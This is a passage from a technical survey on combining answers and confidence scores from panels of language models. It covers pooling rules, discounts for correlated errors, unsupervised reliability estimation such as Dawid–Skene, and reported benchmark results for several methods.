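Suppose model A gives its own answer −0.1 and B's answer −0.2, while model B gives A's answer −0.9 and its own −0.5. Comparing each model's score for its own answer favours A's, at −0.1 against −0.5. Averaging both models' scores for each answer favours B's, at −0.35 against −0.5. If one model gives high scores to everything, it raises all the averages equally, so this bias doesn't change which answer wins. A model whose scores vary more than the others' still has more influence. The average is also not a probability of being right, although the researchers call it "calibrated".

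They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. On ARC, with one answer from each model, it was right 89.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% when ties were broken at random and 86.0% for three samples from Qwen, the strongest member. On six subjects from MMLU, the published scores average 56.5% with the method and 54.5% with random tie-breaks. On GSM8K, with three answers from each model, it raised accuracy only from 76.2% to 77.2%, while nine samples from Qwen reached 82.6%. With one answer per model on GSM8K, the paper reports a rise from 47.9% to 70.0%, but it also gives an oracle accuracy of 70.0% and a score of 71.0% for a variant of the method. The variant can't beat the oracle, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

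The method requires the probabilities that each model assigns to text written by the other models, and many commercial providers do not supply these probabilities. With five models, it also requires 25 scorings per question, although scoring a text is much faster than writing one.

A more demanding option is to train a separate model to estimate confidence. In *Influences on LLM Calibration*, Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) built such an estimator, Calib-n, from BERT, a small language model. It takes the question and all the panel's answers as input and returns a probability for each answer. Because it works from the text, it can give different scores to two answers that the panel's models rated equally, which no recalibration function can do. It also doesn't need the models' own probabilities.

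The researchers trained Calib-n on one group of seven small models and another of five larger ones, using about 1,000 to 2,000 labelled questions from each of four datasets. They then counted how often each method came first across models, datasets and prompts. Calib-n came first more often than the models' token probabilities or stated confidence. But the method that came first most often was an estimator that was given only one model's answers and whose training focused on the cases it predicted worst. The results are stronger evidence for training an estimator than for giving it the whole panel's answers. No method came first in every case, and the counts do not show how large the differences were. Calib-n has one output per panel member, so an operator would have to retrain it to add a model.

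### Why calibrated members do not make a calibrated panel

Even if every model is perfectly recalibrated, the reliability of the combined answer is still unknown. Suppose models A and B answer questions with two options, and their recalibrated scores are 70% and 85%. The table shows how often the panel is right if their errors are independent, and how often it is right if A is also wrong on every question that B gets wrong.

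| | Independent errors | A shares all of B's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when A and B agree | 93% | 82% |
| Accuracy of B's answer when they disagree | 71% | 100% |

Both models are perfectly calibrated in both cases. A panel that reported B's 85% every time would be calibrated over all questions, but its score would be too low for some groups of answers and too high for others. No formula that uses only 70% and 85% can return the right probability in both cases, because that probability also depends on how the models' errors overlap.

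A system that treats the members' answers as independent evidence can be far too confident in the merged answer. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), the panel's merged answers had an average confidence of 99.1% but were right only 76.9% of the time. The study concludes that the merged score needs separate recalibration before anyone uses it as a measure of confidence. An operator can recalibrate a panel with the same methods used for a single model, treating the merged score as the raw score. This requires further labelled questions, and the resulting function may become inaccurate when any member changes.

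## Combining the models' confidence into one probability

Suppose two calibrated members give the same answer, each with 80% confidence. The panel should report 80% if the second member's answer adds no evidence to the first, and a higher probability if it does.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) uses a coin example to show how the combined probability depends on whether forecasters saw the same evidence. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see one flip land heads, so each correctly reports a 67% chance that it is the two-headed coin. If they saw the same flip, the combined probability should stay at 67%. If they saw separate flips, the two heads together raise it to 80%, even though the individual reports are the same.

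### Averaging probabilities

The simplest rule is linear pooling, which takes a plain or weighted average of the members' probabilities. In the coin example it returns 67%, which is right for a shared flip but too low for separate flips. The table shows every possible result of two separate flips. A forecaster who sees tails reports 0%, because the two-headed coin cannot land tails.

| Flips | How often this happens | Average of the two forecasts | True chance of the two-headed coin |
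|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 62.5% | 67% | 80% |
| One head, one tail | 25% | 33% | 0% |
| Both tails | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of calibrated forecasts that differ from one another is miscalibrated. The average is too cautious, meaning that its high probabilities should be higher and its low ones lower.

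If a forecast is calibrated, its covariance with the outcome equals its variance. The covariance of a plain average with the outcome is therefore the mean of the members' variances, which is 0.083 in the coin example. But the variance of the average is only 0.056, because differences between the members partly cancel. If the average were calibrated, these two numbers would be equal. Their ratio is 1.5, so the probability of the outcome tends to change 1.5 times as much as the average forecast does.

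Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to recalibrate the average by passing it through a fitted curve that can push it towards 0% or 100%. The proof assumes that the members are calibrated. If they are overconfident, the caution that averaging adds can help. In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) extend the analysis to forecasts of quantities such as temperature, and suggest that this effect helps explain why averaging has worked so well in practice. They also point out that it would be ideal to pool the information behind the forecasts, but this is rarely possible because experts usually supply only their forecasts.

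### Adding log-odds

Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so their log-odds add. A confidence of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, so if two models agree at 80% and their evidence is independent, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. If they disagree on a question with two options, the software divides one model's odds by the other's. For example, if model A gives its answer 90% (9 to 1) and model B gives the other answer 60% (1.5 to 1), the combined odds for A's answer are 6 to 1, or 86%.

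When the evidence overlaps, adding log-odds counts some of it twice. A discount w between 0 and 1 corrects for this by shrinking the total:

- if the models agree: combined log-odds = w × (log-odds₁ + log-odds₂)
- if they disagree: combined log-odds = w × (log-odds₁ − log-odds₂)

| Rule | Both give the same answer at 80% | A's answer at 90%, B's different answer at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 80% | 65% |
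| Average of log-odds (w = 0.5) | 80% | 71% |
| Discounted sum (w = 0.65) | 86% | 76% |
| Full sum (w = 1) | 94% | 86% |

For two members, a discount of w = 0.5 is the same as averaging the log-odds, so a discount of 0.65 still gives a probability further from 50% than the average does. The discount that matches averaging depends on the size of the panel. For five members it is 0.2, and applying 0.65 to five models that agree at 80% would give 99%.

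Adding log-odds also assumes that each answer had a 50% chance before any model gave evidence. When the starting chance is different, the software should subtract the log-odds of that chance once for every member after the first. Suppose an event has a 10% base rate, and two forecasters with independent evidence each raise their estimate to 30%. The correct combined probability is 62%. Adding the log-odds without the correction gives 16%, because a 30% forecast then counts as evidence against the event.

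The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions. Suppose there are four equally likely options and wrong answers are spread evenly among them. If two independent models agree, each with 80% confidence, they are right 98% of the time, compared with 94% for two options, because they would rarely choose the same wrong option by chance. If they disagree, with 90% and 60% confidence, the more confident model is right 81% of the time, compared with 86% for two options, because both may be wrong.

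### Private knowledge and shared errors

Agreement between models justifies a combined probability closer to 0 or 1 when each model draws on information the others lack. If one model learned a fact from a newspaper archive and another learned it from a scientific article, their agreement is like having two independent pieces of evidence, whereas it is like having only one if both repeat a claim from the same web page.

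Error correlation roughly shows where a real pair falls between these extremes. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of two-option questions and always report 80% confidence. If their error correlation is φ, both are right on a fraction 0.64 + 0.16φ of questions and both are wrong on a fraction 0.04 + 0.16φ. The table applies these formulas to the average correlations from Liu's tests of repeated sampling and mixed panels.

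| Error correlation | Accuracy when the two agree | Discount that gives this figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 94% | 1.00 |
| 0.47 (different families) | 86% | 0.66 |
| 0.68 (one model resampled) | 83% | 0.58 |
| 1 (identical errors) | 80% | 0.50 |

By this estimate, agreement between different models deserves only about 3 percentage points more confidence than agreement between copies of the same model. The actual gap could be larger or smaller. Measured correlations cover questions of all difficulties, and confidence scores already reflect some of that difficulty, so errors may be less correlated among answers given at the same confidence.

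When two models disagree on a two-option question, shared errors instead make the better model's answer more likely to be right, as in the earlier example with scores of 70% and 85%. A single discount for shared errors lowers the confidence whether the models agree or disagree, but shared errors justify lowering it only when the models agree. With more than two options, models that disagree can both be wrong, which is a separate reason for caution.

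Even for models with completely separate sources, the right formula can vary. In another of Satopää and colleagues' examples, there are four equally likely situations, A, B, C and D. The first forecaster learns only whether the situation is A or B, and the second only whether it is A or C. What one learns gives no information about what the other learns. Suppose each forecasts a 70% chance of an event if the answer is yes and 30% if it is no. If both forecast 70%, the situation must be A, and the right combined forecast is the event's chance in A. That chance can be anything from 80% to 100% without changing any of their forecasts. Adding the log-odds of the two 70% forecasts gives 84%, which is only one of the possibilities. An operator therefore has to learn the right combination from past answers.

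### A discount fitted to real pairs

Elahi and colleagues did this for pairs drawn from 14 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They tested 30 pairs, six on each of five benchmarks: college-level questions from MMLU, yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), hate-speech detection (HatEval), and two tests of whether a text supports or opposes a topic (VAST and EZStance). The method has five steps:

1. Each model answers alone, and the software recalibrates its confidence with beta calibration.
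2. Each model reads the other's answer and reasoning, then answers again.
3. A gating rule chooses between each model's two answers. The new answer replaces the old one only if the log-odds of the model's confidence rise by more than a fitted threshold.
4. The software combines the two surviving answers by adding their log-odds if they agree. If they disagree, it keeps the more confident answer and subtracts the other's log-odds.
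5. It multiplies the result by a discount fitted on labelled questions.

Suppose the threshold is a rise of 0.5 in log-odds. If a model's confidence rises from 70% to 75%, its log-odds rise by 0.25, so the old answer stays. If its confidence rises from 70% to 85%, its log-odds rise by 0.89, so the new answer replaces the old one.

The researchers tried two confidence measures. One was the model's stated certainty from 0 to 10, averaged over three requests. The other was a token score, adjusted for how likely the model was to give the same answer without seeing the question. They also tested a variant in which, if one model started out much more confident, only the less confident model read the other's reasoning. This made 120 settings (30 pairs, two measures and two variants).

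The fitted discount was below 1 in 118 of the 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. In the main variant, it cut the average calibration error from 0.100 to 0.055 for token scores and from 0.112 to 0.063 for stated confidence. The discount amounts to temperature scaling the merged score with a temperature of about 1.5, so it barely affected discrimination.

The median is close to the 0.66 calculated above for different families, but that may be a coincidence, because the calculation assumed two options and no discussion. Three of the five benchmarks had more than two options, and the models had read each other's answers.

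Combining the models' confidence mainly helped identify which answers to trust. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve was higher than for the better single model's first answers, by a median of 6.1 points with token scores and 4.7 with stated confidence. The correctness of the answers, measured by a weighted F1 score, changed much less, by between −0.9 and +3.4 points depending on the benchmark and confidence measure.

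An operator who only wants a low calibration error can simply report one model's recalibrated confidence after the discussion. With token scores, this gave an average calibration error of 0.029, about half that of the discounted combination. However, the combination had a better average Brier score (0.206 against 0.221) because it separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. On MMLU, the single model's Brier score was slightly better.

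The discussion contributed little, since combining only the models' first answers gave almost the same area under the curve, with a median difference of 0.08 points for token scores and 0.45 for stated confidence. The method should therefore also work for panels whose members never see one another's answers, though the right discount for them may be higher if discussion makes errors more correlated.

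Of the 30 pairs, 20 combined models from different families and 10 combined two different models from the same family. Elahi and colleagues do not report the discount separately for the two groups, so it is unclear from their results whether agreement between less similar models deserves more confidence. They also tested only pairs of models and one round of discussion. Larger panels and stronger commercial models may need quite different discounts.

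### Averaging only some of the members

Kruse, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, drop some members before averaging. Their method, MUSE, handles yes-or-no questions and selects the members separately for each one:

1. Each model answers ten times, and the share of "yes" answers becomes its probability.
2. The software starts with the model whose probability is furthest from 50%.
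3. It adds the next most confident model and measures how far the selected probabilities lie from their average, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if they are identical.
4. Once the subset has reached a minimum size, the software stops if another model would raise this disagreement by more than a set tolerance. It then averages the probabilities of the selected models.

A more conservative version also penalises models whose probabilities are close to 50%.

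Suppose four models give "yes" probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85% and 20%. Their plain average is 72.5%, but if MUSE drops the last model, the average rises to 90%. This helps if the last model is wrong, but if the first three share a misconception, MUSE removes the only model that was right and makes the panel more confident in the error.

Kruse and colleagues describe the selected subsets as well calibrated, but the selection uses no labelled answers. It favours models that are confident and agree with one another, which is not the same as being well calibrated. The table compares the Brier scores of the first version of MUSE, which chooses from four open models, with those of the best single model or a plain average. Lower scores are better.

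| Task | MUSE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful or untruthful answer (TruthfulQA) | 0.407 | 0.303 (best single model) |
| Heart attack diagnosis | 0.244 | 0.255 (best single model) |
| Death in hospital | 0.105 | 0.102 (plain average) |
| Hospital stay of at least 7 days | 0.260 | 0.078 (plain average) |
| Hospital stay of at least 3 days | 0.275 | 0.410 (plain average) |

The single models in the table used the same ten-answer method as MUSE. MUSE's largest apparent success, on three-day stays, is doubtful. The paper reports a Brier score of 0.410 and a calibration error of 0.070 for the plain average on that task. A forecast with so small a calibration error could not have so high a Brier score, so at least one figure must be wrong. Apart from that result, MUSE is slightly better than the comparison on one task, slightly worse on another and much worse on two. These results only weakly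 support dropping the members that disagree.

### Estimating the reliability of the whole panel

Another approach is to treat the panel as a single system and train software to predict when its answer is right. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for a panel's plurality vote. The panel's 20 members came from four open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4), each used with five prompts. In some tests the members answered alone, and in others they saw some of each other's answers.

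The obvious measure of the panel's confidence is its vote share, the fraction of members that gave the winning answer. The vote share can be too low if the wrong answers are scattered. If ten of the twenty members answer 42 to a mathematics problem and the other ten give ten different numbers, the vote share is 50%, but the probability that 42 is right is much higher. The vote share can be too high if members adopted a wrong answer from one another.

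The method tries to tell these situations apart:

1. For each new question, the software finds the 20 most similar labelled questions and calculates how strongly each pair of members tended to be right or wrong together on them.
2. It builds a graph of the panel. Links join members whose results are correlated or that saw each other's answers, and groups collect those that share a model, a prompt or an answer.
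3. It builds a second graph from a run in which the same members answered the same question alone. This is the "counterfactual" in the title, because it represents the panel without communication.
4. A neural network encodes both graphs and the difference between them, and returns one probability that the panel's answer is right.

The table shows averages over five benchmarks and five communication patterns. The last column is the share of pairs in which a correct panel answer scored higher than an incorrect one.

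| Source of the panel's confidence | Calibration error | Right scored above wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.180 | 72.8% |
| Vote share with Platt scaling | 0.082 | 72.8% |
| DiscoUQ-LLM, an earlier trained method | 0.071 | 73.5% |
| Counterfactual-graph method | 0.056 | 83.6% |

Platt scaling of the vote share removes more than half of the calibration error. The main advantage of the graph method is better discrimination, which no rescaling of the vote share could provide. Most of this advantage comes from the graph of the actual run, which ranked 81.3% of pairs correctly on its own. Adding the counterfactual graph, taken from a run without communication, raised this to 81.9%.

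The gain was by far the largest on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, where vote share ranked 66% of pairs correctly and the network ranked 90% correctly. The network receives the name of the benchmark, a numerical summary of each answer's text and the members' record on similar questions, so it may have partly learned which kinds of task the panel usually fails. That is useful to an operator whose questions resemble the training questions, but it would help less with a new kind of task. The method still worked well on patterns of communication missing from its training, where Huang and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.066.

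Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a similar system on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 800 labelled questions from each of four benchmarks. The system estimates the probability that each model's answer is right from clues such as the similarity between the answers, the models' confidence scores and their past accuracy. Agreement in meaning between the answers was the most informative clue. On 200 test questions from each benchmark, the system's choices were right 4.6 percentage points more often than the best single model and 8.1 points more often than a majority vote. Its Brier scores were also lower.

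### Pooling forecasts from different models

Forecasting gives a more direct test of pooling rules, because every model assigns a probability to the same event. A plain average of probabilities never has a higher squared error than its members have on average, but *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that this guarantee does not extend to averages of log-odds. Suppose two models give an event 99.9% and 50%, and it does not happen. Their mean squared error, or Brier score, is 0.62. Averaging their probabilities gives 75%, which scores 0.56, but averaging their log-odds gives 97%, which scores 0.94. A single extreme forecast can therefore increase the error much more under log-odds averaging. The paper still prefers log-odds averaging on one benchmark because it worked better there, but the advantage was not consistent.

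The choice between simple averages often makes little difference. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that the median of ten forecasts for the same question, and their mean after dropping the highest and lowest, performed about as well as the plain average. All ten came from one forecasting system, so the result may not hold for models of unequal quality.

For a mixed panel, fitted weights can help more. Peng and colleagues fitted a separate weight to each model's probability or log-odds. The weights do not have to add up to one, so the fitted rule can also push the result beyond the average, as a discount of 0.65 does for two models. They used 70 forecasters, each a combination of model, prompt and available information, in 16 groups that had answered the same questions. In each group, they tested whether two weaker forecasters could match the strongest one.

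With weighted probabilities, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest forecaster in 11 of the 16 groups and came within 5% of its Brier score in all 16. Each group contained about 70 pairs of weaker forecasters on average, so an operator who had to choose one in advance might do worse. Recalibrating each forecaster separately could not generally explain the improvement, which suggests that the forecasters contributed different information. Adding more models to the pair did not consistently help.

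*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) compared fitted and simple rules for combining forecasts from 15 models, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models estimated probabilities for 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold Markets, a play-money prediction site. Douven fitted two rules on 160 older questions and tested them on 94 questions resolved after every model's training cut-off. One was a logistic regression, which gives each model a fixed weight, and the other was a small neural network. Both had lower (better) Brier scores than any individual model, the median, and the averages of probabilities and of log-odds. The regression did about as well as the network, so most of the benefit seems to come from weighting the models rather than from more complex patterns in their forecasts.

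The older questions were a poor basis for the weights, because some models may have seen the outcomes in training. On the original set of 208 questions, most of them older, the large commercial models appeared 35.8% more accurate than the small local ones, but on the 94 newer questions the gap was only 8.9%. The fitted rules still did well. An operator with enough recent questions should fit the weights on those resolved after every member's training cut-off, since older ones can give too much weight to models that have memorised the outcomes.

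## Estimating which models to trust without labelled answers

Fitting weights requires questions with known answers. An operator who has none can still estimate how reliable each model is, because models that are usually right tend to agree with one another. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published the classic method for doing this with human raters.

Suppose models A, B and C answer thousands of two-option questions, and nobody knows the right answers. A and B agree on 74% of the questions, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. If two models have accuracies a and b and their errors are independent, they agree on a fraction ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of questions, which rearranges to:

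2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

The left-hand side is 0.48 for A and B, 0.16 for A and C, and 0.12 for B and C. Multiplying 0.48 by 0.16 and dividing by 0.12 gives the square of A's term, 0.64. A's term is therefore 0.8, so A is right 90% of the time. The remaining equations give 80% for B and 60% for C.

The same agreement rates also fit accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40%, so the calculation must assume that the models do better than chance. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* proves that, with three or more options, agreement among groups of three models removes this ambiguity if errors are independent and at least three models have accuracies that differ from chance.

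### The estimation loop

Dawid and Skene's method estimates the answers and the models' reliabilities in turn:

1. Assume that every model has the same reliability, say 60%.
2. For each question, calculate the probability that each candidate answer is right, given which models chose it.
3. Score each model by the average probability of the answers it gave. This score is its new reliability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new reliabilities until they stop changing.

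If three of five models choose answer X, one chooses Y and one chooses Z, the first round gives X a probability of 82% and the others 9% each. The three models that chose X score 0.82 on this question, and the other two score 0.09. Over many questions, models that often give the most probable answer are rated more reliable, and their answers count for more in the next round.

The original method estimates a full table of errors for each rater, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* explains. The table can record, for example, that a model often answers "contradiction" when the right label is "neutral". A simpler version uses one reliability, π, for each model. The model gives the right answer with probability π and each of the m wrong candidates with probability (1 − π)/m. The logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities is the weight of its vote:

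weight = log(πm ÷ (1 − π))

With two wrong candidates, a model that is right 90% of the time has a weight of log 18, or 2.89, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of log 3, or 1.10. The stronger model outvotes two weaker models that agree (combined weight 2.20) but not three (3.30). A model that is less accurate than random guessing gets a negative weight, so its vote counts against the answer it gives.

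The Dawid–Skene method works well when voters are independent. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated independent annotators of unequal accuracy, some of them deliberately misleading, and the method recovered the right label 6 to 7 percentage points more often than a majority vote. The advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points when no annotators were deliberately misleading.

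### Nine small models

*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues) tested the simpler version on nine models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The 1,560 questions came from ARC-Challenge (600), HellaSwag (600, asking for the most plausible continuation of a text), MMLU (240) and GSM8K (120). Individual models were right between 24.4% and 75.0% of the time. The researchers estimated the models' reliabilities from half of the questions, without labels, and scored the method on the other half, averaging over ten random splits.

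They also let each model split its vote. If a model answers A in five of its eight samples and B in the other three, it gives five-eighths of its vote to A and three-eighths to B.

| Method | Needs labelled answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality vote, one answer per model | No | 63.0% |
| Equal weights, divided votes | No | 71.4% |
| Inferred weights, one answer per model | No | 72.3% |
| Best single model | Yes, to identify it | 75.0% |
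| Weights fitted to labelled answers, divided votes | Yes | 76.2% |
| Inferred weights, divided votes | No | 76.9% |
| Oracle | Yes | 94.3% |

Dividing the votes added 8.4 points, and inferred weights added another 5.5. The extra samples did not help by themselves, since a plurality vote over each model's most common answer scored 63.1%.

The weights fitted to labelled answers use the same formula, with each model's measured accuracy as π. The inferred weights were 0.6 points ahead, with a 95% interval of −0.6 to +2.0 points that allows for chance in both the questions and the fitting. The two methods may therefore be equally good, but the test is too small to prove it.

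The inferred weights helped most when at least one model gave the right answer but that answer did not win the plurality vote outright, which happened on a third of the questions. The plurality vote got only 6.2% of these questions right, through lucky tie-breaks, while the weighted panel got 55.5% right. When the right answer did win the plurality vote, the weighted panel also chose it 95.7% of the time.

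The panel's 2-point lead over the best single model, Qwen2.5-3B, came mostly from the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, where the panel scored 79.8% and Qwen 59.8%. The two scored almost the same on ARC and HellaSwag. Using OLMo-2-1B for mathematics and Qwen for everything else would have scored 76.3%, nearly as much as the whole panel, but an operator would need labelled answers to find that rule.

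The panel's extreme overconfidence comes partly from counting eight samples from one model as eight independent pieces of evidence. When Rozza and colleagues counted them as one, average confidence fell from 99.1% to 91.7%, while accuracy barely changed, at 76.7%.

### One weight for every subject

A single weight per model ignores differences in its accuracy between subjects. Qwen2.5-3B was right on 76.5% of the multiple-choice questions and 57.5% of the mathematics problems, while OLMo-2-1B was right on 38.3% and 74.2%. With three wrong candidate answers per question, their overall accuracies give Qwen a weight of 2.2 and OLMo 0.7. Their accuracies in mathematics would give Qwen 1.4 and OLMo 2.2. The single weights therefore favour Qwen, the weaker model in mathematics, whenever the two disagree on a mathematics problem.

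Running the loop separately for each type of task raised the panel's accuracy from 76.9% to 77.3%. The gain was probably small because mathematics made up only 8% of the questions. Finer divisions could help more on a broader set of questions, but each group needs enough questions for a stable estimate. The operator also has to choose the groups without labelled answers to show which divisions matter.

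### Agreement between pairs of models

Ai, Pan and colleagues (*Beyond Majority Voting*, 2025) estimate each model's accuracy from how often pairs of models agree, as in the example with A, B and C. For questions with K options, two models with accuracies a and b should agree on a fraction ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(K − 1). They find the accuracies that best reproduce the agreement between all pairs and convert them into weights with the log-odds formula. They prove that no other rule does better if the accuracies are correct and the errors are independent.

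Another proposed rule, inverse surprising popularity, takes the votes for each answer and subtracts the number that would be expected if the other models had answered differently. Suppose two models that are always right choose A on a two-option question, and two models that guess at random choose B. The vote is tied, but the accurate models always agree with each other, so neither would have chosen A if the other had chosen B. The expected number of votes is 1.67 for A and 2.33 for B. Subtracting these from the two votes each answer received gives A a score of +0.33 and B a score of −0.33, so A wins. The software can return this answer directly or use it as a provisional right answer for estimating each model's accuracy.

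The table shows the results for GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama3.1-8B and Phi-4. The task in UltraFeedback is to choose the better of two responses, and the task in ARMMAN is to predict whether a mother in an Indian health programme will listen to her next phone message.

| Test | Plurality vote | Weights from pairwise agreement | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
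| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

Panels with weaker members gained more. On ARMMAN, a panel of GPT-3.5, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama3.2-1B and Phi-4 scored 70.1% with a plurality vote, 84.3% with pairwise weights and only 68.5% with weights based on provisional answers, so the choice of estimator made a difference of almost 16 points. But all four panels that contained both GPT-3.5 and Phi-4 scored exactly 84.30% with pairwise weights, whichever Qwen and Llama models they included, so the weights probably let one model, most likely Phi-4, decide every question.

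The methods gave more similar results when Rozza and colleagues applied them to their nine models. With one answer per model on the multiple-choice questions, the two versions of Ai and colleagues' weights scored 71.3% and 71.6%. The estimation loop scored 72.4%, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both versions of the weights ranked the models almost perfectly but overestimated the models' accuracy by an average of 14 and 10 points, respectively. Shared errors are a likely cause, since they raise agreement without raising accuracy.

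### Judges that compare texts

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, propose a method called BT-σ for panels that rank texts. Each judge gives a probability that one text is better than another. The method assigns a quality score to each text and a value σ to each judge:

log-odds of preferring text 1 = (quality of text 1 − quality of text 2) ÷ σ

If two texts' quality scores differ by 1, a judge with σ = 0.5 prefers the better text with 88% probability, and a judge with σ = 2 prefers it with 62% probability. The software finds the scores and σ values that best fit all the probabilities, without human labels. Some judges prefer text A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking fits those preferences, so judges that often give inconsistent preferences like these tend to get a large σ and less influence.

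Eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters ranked 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles. Averaging the judges' probabilities gave a mean correlation with human rankings of 0.452, fitting quality scores without σ gave 0.494, and BT-σ gave 0.505. Temperature scaling fitted to human labels gave 0.502. The best judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504 alone, so BT-σ made the panel about as good as its best member without anyone needing to know which one that was. Using a separate σ for each aspect of quality, such as fluency or relevance, raised the correlation only to 0.506.

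Because BT-σ weights judges by their consistency instead of their agreement with the majority, a consistent minority can gain influence, but so can a biased judge that always prefers the longer text. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that, without labels, it is impossible to tell a consistently biased majority from a correct minority. The method also needs token probabilities, so it cannot be used with many commercial models.

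### Why unequal panels gain more

Weights can overturn a plurality only if they differ enough. Suppose four models are right 91%, 89%, 87% and 85% of the time on four-option questions. Their weights range from 3.4 to 2.8, so any two models that agree outweigh any other single model, and the weights matter only when the vote is tied. Ai and colleagues' four stronger models all gave the same answer on 69% of the MMLU questions, and no weighting could change the panel's answer to those.

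Among the nine small models, the same formula gives a weight of 2.2 to a model that is right 75% of the time and 0.36 to one that is right 32% of the time, so one vote from the strong model counts as much as about six from the weak one. Much of the gain on such a panel comes from reversing the loss of accuracy that weak members cause in a plain vote. The nine models' plurality vote scored 12 points below their best member. With one answer per model, the inferred weights narrowed the gap to about 3 points. The panel beat its best member, by 2 points, only when the models could also divide their votes.

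Kohli's nine models were much closer in strength, with accuracies of 64% to 72% on MNLI. Kohli found that established weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting on any dataset. Inferred weights are therefore most useful when the panel is very unequal and there are no labels to show which models are weak.

### When agreement comes from a shared error

All these estimates can fail when models agree because they make the same mistakes. Suppose models A, B and C always give the same answer to two-option questions and are right 60% of the time. D and E are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent of each other and of the other three models' errors. The table shows the reliabilities the estimation loop assigns when it starts every model at 60%.

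| | True accuracy | After one round | After two rounds | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 60% | 77% | 97% | 100% |
| D and E | 80% | 63% | 58% | 56% |

A, B and C outvote D and E in every disagreement, so the loop treats their answers as probably right and rewards them. Eventually the panel always follows A, B and C, and is right 60% of the time but almost completely confident. Counting A, B and C as a single voter would have made the panel right 83% of the time.

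Models in real panels share errors less completely, but shared errors still account for most of a vote's mistakes. On 13,886 MMLU questions, at least two of Ai and colleagues' four stronger models chose the same wrong option. These questions accounted for about 98% of the plurality vote's errors. Pairwise weights raised accuracy on them only from 17.2% to 24.8%.

Accounting for shared errors does not necessarily improve accuracy. When two of Rozza and colleagues' small models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 10 to 12 points more often than independent errors would predict. The researchers therefore added a "lure" to the calculation, a wrong answer that could attract several models. When the votes were divided, this lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.6 points.

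The loop can also settle on a solution that is obviously wrong. Of the 84 three-model panels that the nine small models can form, 58 collapsed to an average accuracy of 15.8% when the software counted each model's eight samples as one piece of evidence. The estimated reliabilities had become so low that every vote for an answer counted against it. No panel collapsed when the software counted the samples separately and the loop began from its usual starting point.

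An operator can detect such a collapse without labels by comparing the panel's answers with a plurality vote. The collapsed panels agreed with the plurality on an average of 17% of questions, and the others on 67%. Flagging panels with less than 40% agreement would have caught 54 of the 58 collapsed panels and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 26. But this check cannot detect a wrong answer that enough models share to win the vote, because the panel and the plurality then agree.

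Contradictions can expose some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models to judge a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is true. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. The check shows a shared error rate of at least 6%, but the actual rate is 10%, because the check misses the 4 pairs in which at least one model rejects the true claim.

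### Separating quality from shared bias

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate the judges' shared biases from their perception of quality. Their method assumes that a judge's score depends on the true quality of a response and on other features, such as its length, that influence several judges at once. It has four steps:

1. The software measures how the judges' scores vary together across many responses.
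2. It separates links between particular judges from broad patterns that affect many of them.
3. It treats the strongest broad pattern as quality and the others as shared biases.
4. It combines the scores into an estimate of quality, giving more weight to judges that follow the quality pattern closely.

CARE has one version for numerical scores, CARE-SVD, and another for categories and preferences, CARE-Tensor. CARE-Tensor divides the judges into three groups that should be independent after accounting for quality and shared biases, then uses agreement across the groups to estimate quality and those biases.

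The researchers tested CARE on 12 datasets with panels of 11 to 20 open models, none larger than 14 billion parameters. CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores. The largest reduction in error the paper highlights is 26.8% on UltraFeedback, compared with a majority vote. Compared with a plain average of the scores, the reduction on that dataset was 9%. The table shows accuracy on the other six datasets, where the judges labelled toxic comments or chose between two texts.

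| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 74.9% |
| PKU-Better | 70.1% | 55.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-Safer | 69.8% | 54.8% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 81.4% |

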